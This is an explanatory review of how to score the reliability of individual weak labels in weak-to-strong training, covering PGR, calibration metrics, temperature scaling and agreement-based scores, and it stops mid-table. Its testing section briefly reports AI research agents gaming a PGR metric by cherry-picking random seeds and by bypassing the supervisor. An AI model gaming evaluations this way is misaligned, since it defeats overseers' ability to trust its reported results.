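# Estimating the reliability of individual weak labels without ground truth

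## What a reliability score estimates and how it is tested

Weak-to-strong generalization is a way of training a capable AI model (the strong student) on answers from a less capable source (the weak supervisor). The supervisor is a small model or a person judging work beyond their skill. The student often ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the setup in 2023 as an analogy for a problem they expected to face later, when people would have to supervise AI systems whose work they could not evaluate, such as a million lines of complicated code.

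A weak label is the supervisor's answer to one example. Some weak labels are wrong, and in the situation the setup imitates, nobody can check which ones. A reliability score is a number computed for one weak label, without its true answer, that should rise with the chance that the label is correct. A developer can use good scores to drop doubtful labels, give them less weight in training or replace them. If the scores are bad, the developer may throw out correct labels without knowing it.

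### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the procedure on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on the human preference data behind ChatGPT. For a language task they started from examples with known true labels and split them in half, keeping related examples (two questions about the same passage, for instance) on the same side. Then:

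1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the first half, using the true labels. This model became the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled the second half. Its answers were soft labels, meaning probabilities over the possible answers: 0.8 for "correct" and 0.2 for "incorrect", say.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half, using only the weak labels.
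4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to find the accuracy it could have reached.

The supervisor has to label new examples because on its own training data it would partly repeat the true labels it had learned. The student never trains on true labels, which the researchers keep for the comparison model and for testing.

To summarize the outcome they defined the performance gap recovered (PGR):

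PGR = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on true labels − weak supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well with weak labels as with true ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports results on SciQ, a set of science questions. The supervisor, the small model GPT-2, was right 64.7% of the time. The student, Qwen-14B, reached 77.9% when trained on weak labels and 93.4% when trained on true labels. With weak labels it beat the supervisor by 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, so the PGR is 0.46. PGR can also be negative, as on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, where a student trained with one method scored 62.2% and its supervisor scored 64.9%.

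PGR is a ratio, so it doesn't show the size of the gain. With a better supervisor, at 83.8% on SciQ, the same student reached 88.1%, and the PGR was again about 0.45, for a gain of only 4.3 points. The ratio also depends on the starting point. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses a similar-looking figure called recovery, which starts from the student's accuracy before fine-tuning instead of the supervisor's accuracy. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, one of the paper's supervisors averaged 52.6%. The largest student averaged 79.4% before fine-tuning, 86.0% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% after fine-tuning on true labels. Recovery is therefore 87%, while PGR would be 97%, and PGR would already have been 78% before the student was fine-tuned on any weak labels.

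### Reliability and average accuracy

The reliability of a weak label is the probability that this label is correct, given everything one can observe about it without the true answer:

r = P(weak label = true label | evidence)

The evidence may include the question, the label, the supervisor's stated probability and other models' answers. A reliability score estimates r, or at least correlates with it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues define their scores this way, as does *DC-W2S* (2026), a study of weak labels for the steps of biological reasoning. *DC-W2S* treats the average of 1 − r as a separate quantity, the noise level.

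Two supervisors with the same average accuracy can differ in how much the reliability of their individual labels varies. Suppose that each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. The first errs on a random fifth of them, so 0.8 is the only justified score for any of its labels. The second is always right on 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%, getting half of those right. A method that recognized the guesses could score them 0.5 and the remaining labels 1.0.

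A label is either right or wrong, and the probability reflects the uncertainty that remains given the evidence. One method can give a label 0.8 while another, using more evidence, gives it 0.95. Both can be accurate if 80% of the labels that the first method scores at 0.8 are correct and 95% of the labels that the second scores at 0.95 are correct. So a label has no single reliability that all scores should match.

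### Four kinds of label error

The evidence that helps in judging a label depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes. The simplest case is uniformly random error. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) describe it with a single number δ, the probability that any given label is wrong. With K classes, each wrong class is equally likely, with probability δ/(K − 1). Nothing about an example predicts whether its label is wrong, but a wrong label can still stand out because it conflicts with the labels on similar examples.

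With class-dependent error, the chance of a mistake varies with the true class. The transition matrix lists the probability that an example of class i is labeled j. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of crowdsourced image labels, where workers mix up classes that look alike. Under this kind of error, the label alone gives some information about whether it is correct. If a supervisor mislabels 5% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones, and the two classes are equally common, then the label "negative" is right 93% of the time and the label "positive" only 76%.

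Error can also depend on the individual example. Labelers are more likely to misdiagnose a blurry X-ray than a sharp one, whatever the patient has. Burns and colleagues say their own weak labels have this kind of error, which is harder to deal with than random error. Islam and colleagues produced such errors deliberately by having a pool of classifiers label blurred or otherwise degraded images. Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two established methods for training on noisy labels, then failed in ways they did not when the errors came from fallible raters at comparable noise levels. A developer therefore cannot tell from the error rate alone how much trouble the errors will cause.

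Systematic error follows a rule that a model can learn, so similar examples get the same wrong label. For example, a supervisor that misreads negation will mislabel a whole group of sentences. This category overlaps with class-dependent and example-dependent error. Because the wrong labels agree with one another, none of them looks odd beside its neighbours. Much of the theory excludes the worst systematic error by assumption. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* allows error to vary between examples, but requires that at every example the chance of mislabelling a positive and the chance of mislabelling a negative add up to less than 1. A supervisor that reverses the label of every negated sentence violates this condition, because the sum on those sentences is 2. Systematic error also affects training differently from random error. When Burns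 and colleagues flipped the same number of labels either at random or on the longest prompts, the resulting students were very different.

### Testing a score against withheld labels

Testing a reliability score requires true labels. Researchers usually take a dataset that has them, hide them from the method while it computes the weak labels and scores, and then use them to mark each weak label right or wrong. Even when the labels are hidden, developers can tune a method to them by checking the results many times. Burns and colleagues checked against the true labels repeatedly while adjusting their methods, so they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods without access to the labels. A remote server returned only the agents' PGR, but some agents still gamed it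 by cherry-picking random seeds.

The ten weak labels below are invented. Six are right and four are wrong, and three different scores rate them.

| Label | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 6 | yes | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
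| 7 | yes | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 8 | no | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 9 | no | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | no | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. Score A orders 22 of them properly, so its AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. It fails on two pairs because label 5, which is wrong, outranks the correct labels 6 and 7. Score B ranks the labels in the same order as score A, so it has the same AUROC. Score C is the same for every label, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the value for guessing. AUROC depends only on order, so it suits scores whose actual values mean little. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it for that reason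 to evaluate a model's self-reported confidence and counts of agreeing answers.

Calibration is the match between stated probability and frequency: of the labels scored 0.8, 80% should be correct. The common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups labels into bins of similar scores and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ over bins of (labels in bin / all labels) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

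With five bins of equal width, all of score A's values fall in the top bin. They average 0.945 and the labels' accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is 0.345. Score B's values fall in three bins. The top four labels average 0.92 and are all correct (a gap of 0.08), the next three average 0.667 and two are correct (no gap), and the last three average 0.10 and are all wrong (a gap of 0.10). Weighting each gap by the share of labels in its bin gives an ECE of 0.062.

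ECE depends on the choice of bins. If all ten labels share one bin, the ECE of score B falls to 0.002, because its average is almost exactly 0.6. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't require a bin width.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the reliability score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The Brier score depends on both ranking and calibration, and *EpiCaR* (2026) describes how it splits into three parts: calibration, resolution (how far accuracy differs between high and low scores) and uncertainty. The uncertainty part depends only on average accuracy, and here it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

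Purity is the share of correct labels among those kept. Under score A or B, purity is 1.0 for the four highest-scoring labels, 0.80 for the top five and 0.86 for the top seven, so a purity figure is hard to interpret without the share of labels kept.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| ECE, five bins | 0.345 | 0.062 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
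| Purity, top five kept | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 on average |

Score A ranks labels well but is badly calibrated. Its Brier score is worse than that of score C, which gives every label the same number, because A gives 0.90 or more to four wrong labels. Score C has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing between labels. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this degenerate case, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues came close to it in practice. They trained a correctness predictor on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, where it had an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.56. Calibration can also get worse as ranking improves. When they used 50,000 training examples instead of 10,000, their chess predictor's AUROC rose from 0.89 to 0.96, but its ECE also rose, from 0.010 to 0.020.

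Poor calibration matters for some uses and not for others. A and B work equally well for keeping the best half of the labels. But a cutoff of 0.9 keeps all ten labels under A and only three under B, all three of them correct. Rescaling A to match B doesn't change the ranking, but a developer can't tell how far to lower A's scores without some true labels, or at least a sound estimate of the supervisor's average accuracy.

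### Purity and easy examples

A score can achieve high purity by detecting only how difficult each question is. Suppose half the questions in a pool are easy, with 95% of their labels right, and half are hard, with 55% right. A score that detects only difficulty gives 0.95 to each easy question and 0.55 to each hard one. Keeping the top half raises purity from 0.75 to 0.95. The score is perfectly calibrated and has a respectable AUROC of 0.77. Yet it cannot separate right labels from wrong ones among the hard questions, and a developer who uses it to keep the top half discards every hard question.

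Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their filter clearly favoured easy examples. It uses neural trust functions, which are small networks that predict correctness from the supervisor's internal activations. When the filter selected from a pool of olympiad mathematics problems with one supervisor, the share of problems at the easiest level rose from 12% of the pool to 57% of the selection, while the share at the two hardest levels fell from 67% to 12%.

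How well models trained on easy examples handle hard ones varies by task. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles whose labels were all correct, then tested them on hard puzzles. The models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often performed well.

One safeguard is to compute AUROC separately within groups of similar difficulty. Wang and colleagues go further and hold the question fixed. They studied confidence scores for a model's own answers, and besides using full question sets, they tested the scores on questions that one saved version from the model's training answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. A score that depends only on the question cannot do well on such a set. For the 8-billion-parameter model Marin, a score based on the probability the model gave its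 answer had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set of Jeopardy questions, close to the 0.890 of a predictor trained on the versions being tested. On the contrasting questions, the score's AUROC was 0.760 and the predictor's was 0.825. Part of the score's success on the full set probably came from telling easy questions from hard ones. Even the 0.760 should be read with caution, because the later version is usually the correct one. On another trivia dataset, a rule that simply favoured the later version of this model reached 0.783.

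### Student performance as evidence

The remaining test is to train a student on the selected or reweighted labels and see whether it does better. Developers care most about this result, but it is indirect evidence about the score, partly because selection changes the examples the student sees as well as the labels.

The chess experiments of Uzunoğlu and colleagues separate the two effects. About 95% of the moves that their filter kept matched the reference move in the dataset. They replaced the other 5% with the reference moves and trained a 14-billion-parameter student, which solved 43.6% of the test puzzles. The same model solved 39.9% after training on an equal number of unfiltered puzzles with reference moves. Every label in both training sets was correct by the dataset's standard, so the 3.7-point difference came from the choice of puzzles. The filter's easier mix of puzzles can at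 most only partly explain its benefit for this student. Training on randomly chosen weak labels with the same mix of difficulties gave 35.9%, less than the 38.1% from weak labels that were not matched for difficulty. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student, however, the easier mix accounted for most of the gain.

The student did best, at 44.1%, when the supervisor's own moves were kept, including the supposedly wrong ones. A chess engine often rated these supposedly wrong moves above the reference moves. When reference labels are imperfect, measured purity understates the true figure, and a reliability score's correct estimates can be counted as errors.

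Students also absorb some errors more than others. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed students trained by linear methods with squared-error loss. In their main case, the part of the supervisor's error that follows patterns the student can represent passes to the student in full, and the rest drops out. In one of their examples, two supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but their students' errors are 3 and 6. AUROC and purity count a wrong label the same whether or not the student would have absorbed the mistake. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can, in general, determine whether the student will improve on its supervisor. In one construction, the same observations fit two possible worlds, one where the student's squared error is 3 below the supervisor's and one where it is 1 above. Testing by student performance therefore needs true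 labels, as the other measures do.

A student can also improve for reasons unconnected with the weak labels. On a mathematics task, Wen and colleagues' agents found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct, so they could raise PGR by using that answer and ignoring the supervisor. A gain in PGR is evidence for a reliability score only when the comparison run has the same number of examples, a similar mix of difficulty and the same training method.

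### Sources of evidence

A developer can estimate a label's reliability from the supervisor's stated confidence and from whether it gives the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. The developer can also check whether other supervisors agree with the label and compare it with the labels on similar examples. Other evidence comes from the strong student, including its loss on each label during training and its predictions for examples left out of training. Where other tasks have true labels, the developer can train a predictor of correctness on those tasks and apply it to the task that lacks them.

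## Using the supervisor's own confidence

A language model computes probabilities as it writes an answer, so a developer who uses one to label data can get a confidence score with almost no extra computation. The developer can also ask the supervisor, whether a model or a person, how sure it is. In most tests, both kinds of score separate right labels from wrong ones better than chance. The scores are usually too high, though, and this problem tends to be worse in small models, which are the most likely to be used as weak supervisors.

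### Scores from output probabilities

For a question with K possible answers, a model computes a raw number z_k, its logit, for each answer k. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Developers derive three common scores from these probabilities. Maximum softmax probability is the probability of the most likely answer, which is normally the weak label itself. The margin is the gap between the two most likely answers. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the answers:

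H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and ln K when all K answers are equally likely, so low entropy means high confidence. The table gives the scores for two invented questions with four possible answers each.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2, 1.8, −2, −2 |
| Probabilities | 0.64, 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.54, 0.44, 0.01, 0.01 |
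| Maximum probability | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Margin | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Maximum probability and margin both rank question 1 as more certain. Entropy ranks question 2 as more certain because almost all its probability lies on two answers, even though those two are almost equally likely. When there are only two possible answers, all three scores rank labels identically, because the margin is 2p − 1, where p is the maximum probability, and entropy falls as p rises from 0.5 to 1.

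A written answer consists of several tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a probability that depends on the question x and on the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer, but it penalizes long answers. The usual remedy is the length-normalized log-probability, which averages the logarithms over the n tokens:

score = (1/n) Σ_t ln p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

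Suppose a supervisor is asked for the first US president and answers "George Washington", assigning probability 0.50 to "George" and 0.98 to "Washington" after it. The whole answer has probability 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. The length-normalized log-probability is (ln 0.50 + ln 0.98) / 2 = −0.36. Its exponential is 0.70, the geometric mean of the two token probabilities.

Some of the missing probability may belong to the same answer worded differently. If the supervisor had a 0.45 chance of writing just "Washington", it gave the right president a total probability of 0.94, and neither 0.49 nor 0.70 reflects that. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by showing models lettered options and reading the probability of each letter. In that format, their largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions.

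### Asking the supervisor how sure it is

Verbalized confidence is a probability that the supervisor states along with its answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) asked models for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. In other versions, they asked for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the most probable one. The method works with people and with commercial models that hide their token probabilities.

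Kadavath and colleagues instead asked a model to judge its own answer. They sampled an answer, showed it to the model again with the question, and asked whether it was true or false. They called the probability the model gave to "True" P(True). Because only two replies are possible, the probability is no longer split among different wordings of the same answer. The models tended to overrate their own answers. P(True) became well calibrated when the prompt included several worked examples, although these improved AUROC less.

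In 2023, verbalized confidence looked like a better choice for chat models than agreement between sampled answers. On the science questions of SciQ, Tian and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.234 for ChatGPT's stated confidence with one guess and 0.065 with four. Because many commercial models did not reveal token probabilities, they compared this with the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one, which had an ECE of 0.256. On TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions, stated confidence with four guesses still had an ECE of 0.203.

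### Why confidence is often too high

One cause of overconfidence is the supervisor's own training. Fine-tuning reduces the negative logarithm of the probability that the supervisor gives to the true label. Even after the supervisor gets a training example right, fine-tuning can still reduce this loss by raising that probability, for example from 0.9 to 0.99. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), an image classifier's test error fell from 29% to 27% during one stretch of training, while its loss on the test images rose. It picked the right class more often, but its probabilities became less accurate.

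*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes an earlier finding that accuracy and calibration both get worse on inputs unlike the training data. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven language models on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions in African languages. Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.429 and verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.561, while in English the two were about equally well calibrated. This matters for weak-to-strong training because the supervisor will often label questions unlike the ones it learned from.

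Post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, can also damage calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions. The ECE rose from 0.149 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.251 after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then left it almost unchanged, at 0.252. Tian and colleagues suggest that calibration can suffer because reinforcement learning from human feedback encourages a model to put its probability on the preferred answers instead of matching how often each answer is right.

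### Results from recent models

More recent results are less favourable to verbalized confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) compared it with token probabilities for five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and computed the geometric mean of its token probabilities under different prompts.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
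|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Token probabilities ranked the answers worse than verbalized confidence with one prompt and better with the other. A developer should therefore take these probabilities from the prompt that produced the label. Even there, they were too high. They averaged 0.732, and their mean exceeded the accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

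Verbalized confidence is less reliable because many models rarely output a low number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from each of three small models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also received high numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes the same pattern in instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time.

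Training can lower these numbers without making them more useful for choosing labels. When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalized badly calibrated confidence, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model may still contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence provides. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, almost unrelated to the direction in them that carries verbalized confidence.

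Some large models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% confidence. The worst was the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105, but one person is little evidence about human supervisors in general.

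Within each model family, the larger model of a generation had the lower Brier score. Part of that advantage probably comes from accuracy, which the Brier score also rewards. But calibration alone shows a similar trend. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the ECE of answer probabilities on MedMCQA for three sizes of post-trained Qwen2.5 and found 0.324 at 7 billion parameters, 0.273 at 14 billion and 0.206 at 32 billion.

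### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number. It divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that a developer who has soft labels but no logits can get the same result by raising each probability to the power 1/T and then dividing by the total.

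To fit T, the developer needs examples with true labels that the supervisor did not train on. The best T is the one that minimizes the average of −ln p(true label) over those examples. Suppose a supervisor answers 100 held-out yes-or-no questions, always with probability 0.95, and gets 80 right. The fitted temperature must turn 0.95 into 0.80:

T = ln(0.95/0.05) / ln(0.80/0.20) = 2.94 / 1.39 = 2.12

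The developer then applies the same T to the unlabelled pool, where a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.90 and one of 0.70 becomes 0.60.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 0.165 to 0.013. A more flexible method with thousands of parameters overfitted the held-out labels and raised the ECE to 0.255. Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple temperature adjustment made their models fairly well calibrated again after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

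Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out examples come from the same distribution as the ones the model will label. In weak-to-strong training, a developer could set aside some of the true labels used to train the supervisor. But if the held-out questions are easier than the unlabelled ones, the fitted temperature will probably be too low. If the supervisor makes no mistakes on the held-out set, fitting pushes T towards 0 and every score towards 1. Mattei and Loureiro suggest guarding against this by keeping T at 1 or above.

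Temperature scaling never changes which answer is most likely. With two possible answers, it also leaves the ranking of the labels unchanged, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes, so it cannot improve AUROC or the purity of the top half. With more answers, it can reorder labels. At T = 3, the top answer's probability falls from 0.64 to 0.38 for question 1 in the first table and from 0.54 to 0.41 for question 2, so question 2 ranks higher. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the two unlikely answers to question 2, but they start so low that the top answer loses less. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) analyses such reversals and expects them to affect very few examples. Ranking by the difference between the top two logits avoids these reversals, since dividing every logit by T preserves the order of those differences.

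Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces each score with the measured accuracy of its bin, so many labels end up tied. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning lowered AUROC in its tests.

### Adjusting confidence without labels

Sorting labels by confidence needs no calibration. Uzunoğlu and colleagues sorted labels by length-normalized log-probability as a baseline for their trained correctness predictor, and it usually helped students less than the predictor did. Soft labels do need calibrated probabilities. According to the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student that closely imitates a badly calibrated supervisor inherits its calibration error.

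A developer who has no true labels can choose T using an estimate of the supervisor's overall accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro describe choosing T so that average confidence equals accuracy. Researchers normally measure that accuracy on labelled examples, but the calculation uses only the overall figure. If the average confidence in a pool is 0.93 and the developer has good reason to think that 75% of the labels are right, they can raise T until the average falls to 0.75. This corrects the average, but the scores can still be too high for some groups of labels and too low for others. Any error in the accuracy estimate also shifts the average score by the same amount.

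The supervisor's pretrained version can serve as another reference for calibration, since it is often better calibrated than the post-trained model. Luo, Wang and colleagues run both models on unlabelled questions, keep the ones where they choose the same answer, and fit the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's. They leave out disagreements because the pretrained model's confidence is then in a different answer, and including them can make the temperature far too high.

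The method reduced Gemma-3-12B-Instruct's average expected calibration error (ECE) across the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. Ordinary temperature scaling, which had true labels for only a small set of questions in each subject, reached 0.097.

Disagreements are too common to discard lightly. Luo, Lin and colleagues found median disagreement rates of 29% on MedMCQA and 47% on MathQA's mathematics questions. Their method, SupportCal, gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the pretrained version and other pretrained models of similar size both assign the post-trained model's answer nearly as much probability as their top answer. The ECE figures below are for post-trained models on MedMCQA.

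| Model | Answer probability | Verbalized confidence | Fitted on agreements only | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.504 | 0.536 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.380 | 0.429 | 0.054 | 0.045 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.301 | 0.329 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.231 | 0.285 | 0.030 | 0.028 |

The improvements are large, and the smallest model gains the most. But both methods rely on the pretrained model being well calibrated on the task, which a developer cannot check without true labels. They also fit only a temperature, so they do little to improve ranking. Luo, Wang and colleagues report that after calibration the labels above any fixed cutoff were more accurate. This is probably because calibration lowered the scores, leaving fewer labels above the cutoff, and a developer could have gotten much the same benefit by raising the cutoff on the original scores.

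### Signs of a failing score

A few checks can expose a bad score without true labels, and the easiest is to plot the scores. If nearly all of them lie close to 1, or the supervisor uses only a few values, the scores do little to distinguish one label from another. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated probabilities fell almost entirely near 25% or between 80% and 100%, while Claude Opus 4.6's covered the whole range. Scores near 1 may still be accurate if the supervisor is right almost every time. Guo and colleagues reported a news classifier with 3% error whose ECE was below 0.01 before any correction. The developer should therefore compare the average score with whatever is known about the supervisor's accuracy.

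Confidence should also fall on harder questions. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested their calibration-trained Qwen3-8B on two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. A developer who knows that one part of the pool is harder, such as the later problems in a set of exams, can check whether average confidence is lower there without knowing any answers.

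Another check is to rescore the same labels after slightly changing the prompt. If their ranking changes a lot, the score depends heavily on the prompt. Kim and Kang found that moving the word "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply made little difference, but adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the AUROC of the token probabilities from 0.549 to about 0.72. The answers were the same in both cases, and neither prompt asked for a confidence estimate.

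A developer can test verbalized confidence and P(True) by replacing the supervisor's answer with the answer to a different question. If confidence stays high, the score is useless for judging labels. Kim and Kang used such replacements to check that verbalized confidence could fall at all. In a harder test, they supplied plausible wrong answers from other models. Verbalized confidence barely separated these from correct answers, and it was higher for wrong answers that the model itself had given.

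## Asking the supervisor again: repeated samples and reworded prompts

A developer can also ask the supervisor the same question several times and count how often it gives the same answer. This needs only the answers, so it works with commercial models that hide their probabilities and, in principle, with people. It takes more computation than reading a probability, about ten times as much for ten answers. In most tests, labels that the supervisor repeats are more often correct. But agreement only measures how stable an answer is, and a supervisor can make the same mistake every time.

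### What sampling and rewording vary

A language model usually draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prompt can produce different answers. Repeated sampling keeps the prompt fixed and varies only these random draws. If the answer is a single letter and the developer can read its probability, sampling adds nothing, because the share of samples with the answer B approaches the probability of B. Sampling is more useful when the model writes out its reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering, because many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer and it is impractical to add up all their probabilities. Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues published in 2023, samples several chains of thought and takes the most common final answer. The share of samples that end in this answer can serve as its reliability score.

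Rewording changes the prompt in a way that should not change the answer, such as paraphrasing the question or reordering the choices. It can expose mistakes that repeated sampling misses. Suppose a supervisor picks whichever of two options comes first 95% of the time. About 95% of repeated samples from one prompt will then give the same answer. If half the prompts reverse the order, each option gets about half the answers, and the apparent confidence disappears. Rewording also helps when the supervisor always chooses the most likely token, because repeated samples are then identical whether or not the label is correct.

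A careless paraphrase can change what the question asks, and the resulting disagreement is then not evidence about the original label. Reordering the choices also offers limited variety, with 24 possible orders for four choices and only two for two choices.

Free-form answers are harder to compare than letters or numbers. If five samples read "George Washington", "Washington", "It was Washington", "President Washington" and "John Adams", a program that compares the text finds five different answers. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed in 2023, first groups answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other in the context of the question. The developer then computes entropy over the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability. In the example, four answers mean Washington and one means Adams,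 so the entropy is 0.50. Without grouping it would be 1.61. The score depends on correct grouping, so if the judging model treats "12 March" and "12 May" as equivalent, the entropy will be too low.

### Scores from reworded prompts

In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used reworded prompts to estimate the reliability of weak labels. For multiple-choice questions, they put the choices in N different orders and collected one answer for each. For mathematics problems, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the question N times. They then computed the frequency p_k of each distinct answer by dividing the number of times it appeared by N. When the choices are reordered, answers must be counted by their content instead of their letter, since option A may have become option C.

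They used the frequencies in two ways. Entropy, with the frequencies in place of the model's own probabilities, gives one score for the whole question. The other score rates each answer separately, using a softmax with temperature T = 0.2:

s_k = exp(p_k / T) / Σ_j exp(p_j / T)

In their example, a supervisor answers a question five times, giving 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The entropy of these answers is −(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 1.05.

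| Answer | Frequency | exp(frequency / 0.2) | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 7.39 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 7.39 | 0.42 |

The scores rank 2% last but cannot distinguish 5% from 10%. They are also not calibrated probabilities. If four of five answers agree, the softmax turns a frequency of 0.80 into a score of 0.95, and the formula does not relate either number to the supervisor's accuracy.

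Entropy can mislead a developer who has already chosen a label. Suppose the label is 2%, and of ten further answers, nine are 10% and one is 2%. The entropy is only 0.33, which looks reassuring, although the label is probably wrong. The label's frequency among the ten answers is a better indicator here, because its low value of 0.1 correctly suggests that the label is unreliable.

Guo and Yang tested their scores on Hellaswag (commonsense sentence endings), MMLU, ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics). On all four datasets, the accuracy of the weak labels fell steadily as entropy rose. They then kept the lowest-entropy half of the questions and trained students on the answers. Because each question had several answers, they also ran a version with the filtered data sampled down to the original dataset's size. The table gives student accuracy for four of the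 16 combinations of dataset and model pair, all with Llama2-7B as the supervisor.

| Student and dataset | Supervisor | No filter | Filtered, same size | Filtered, all answers | True labels |
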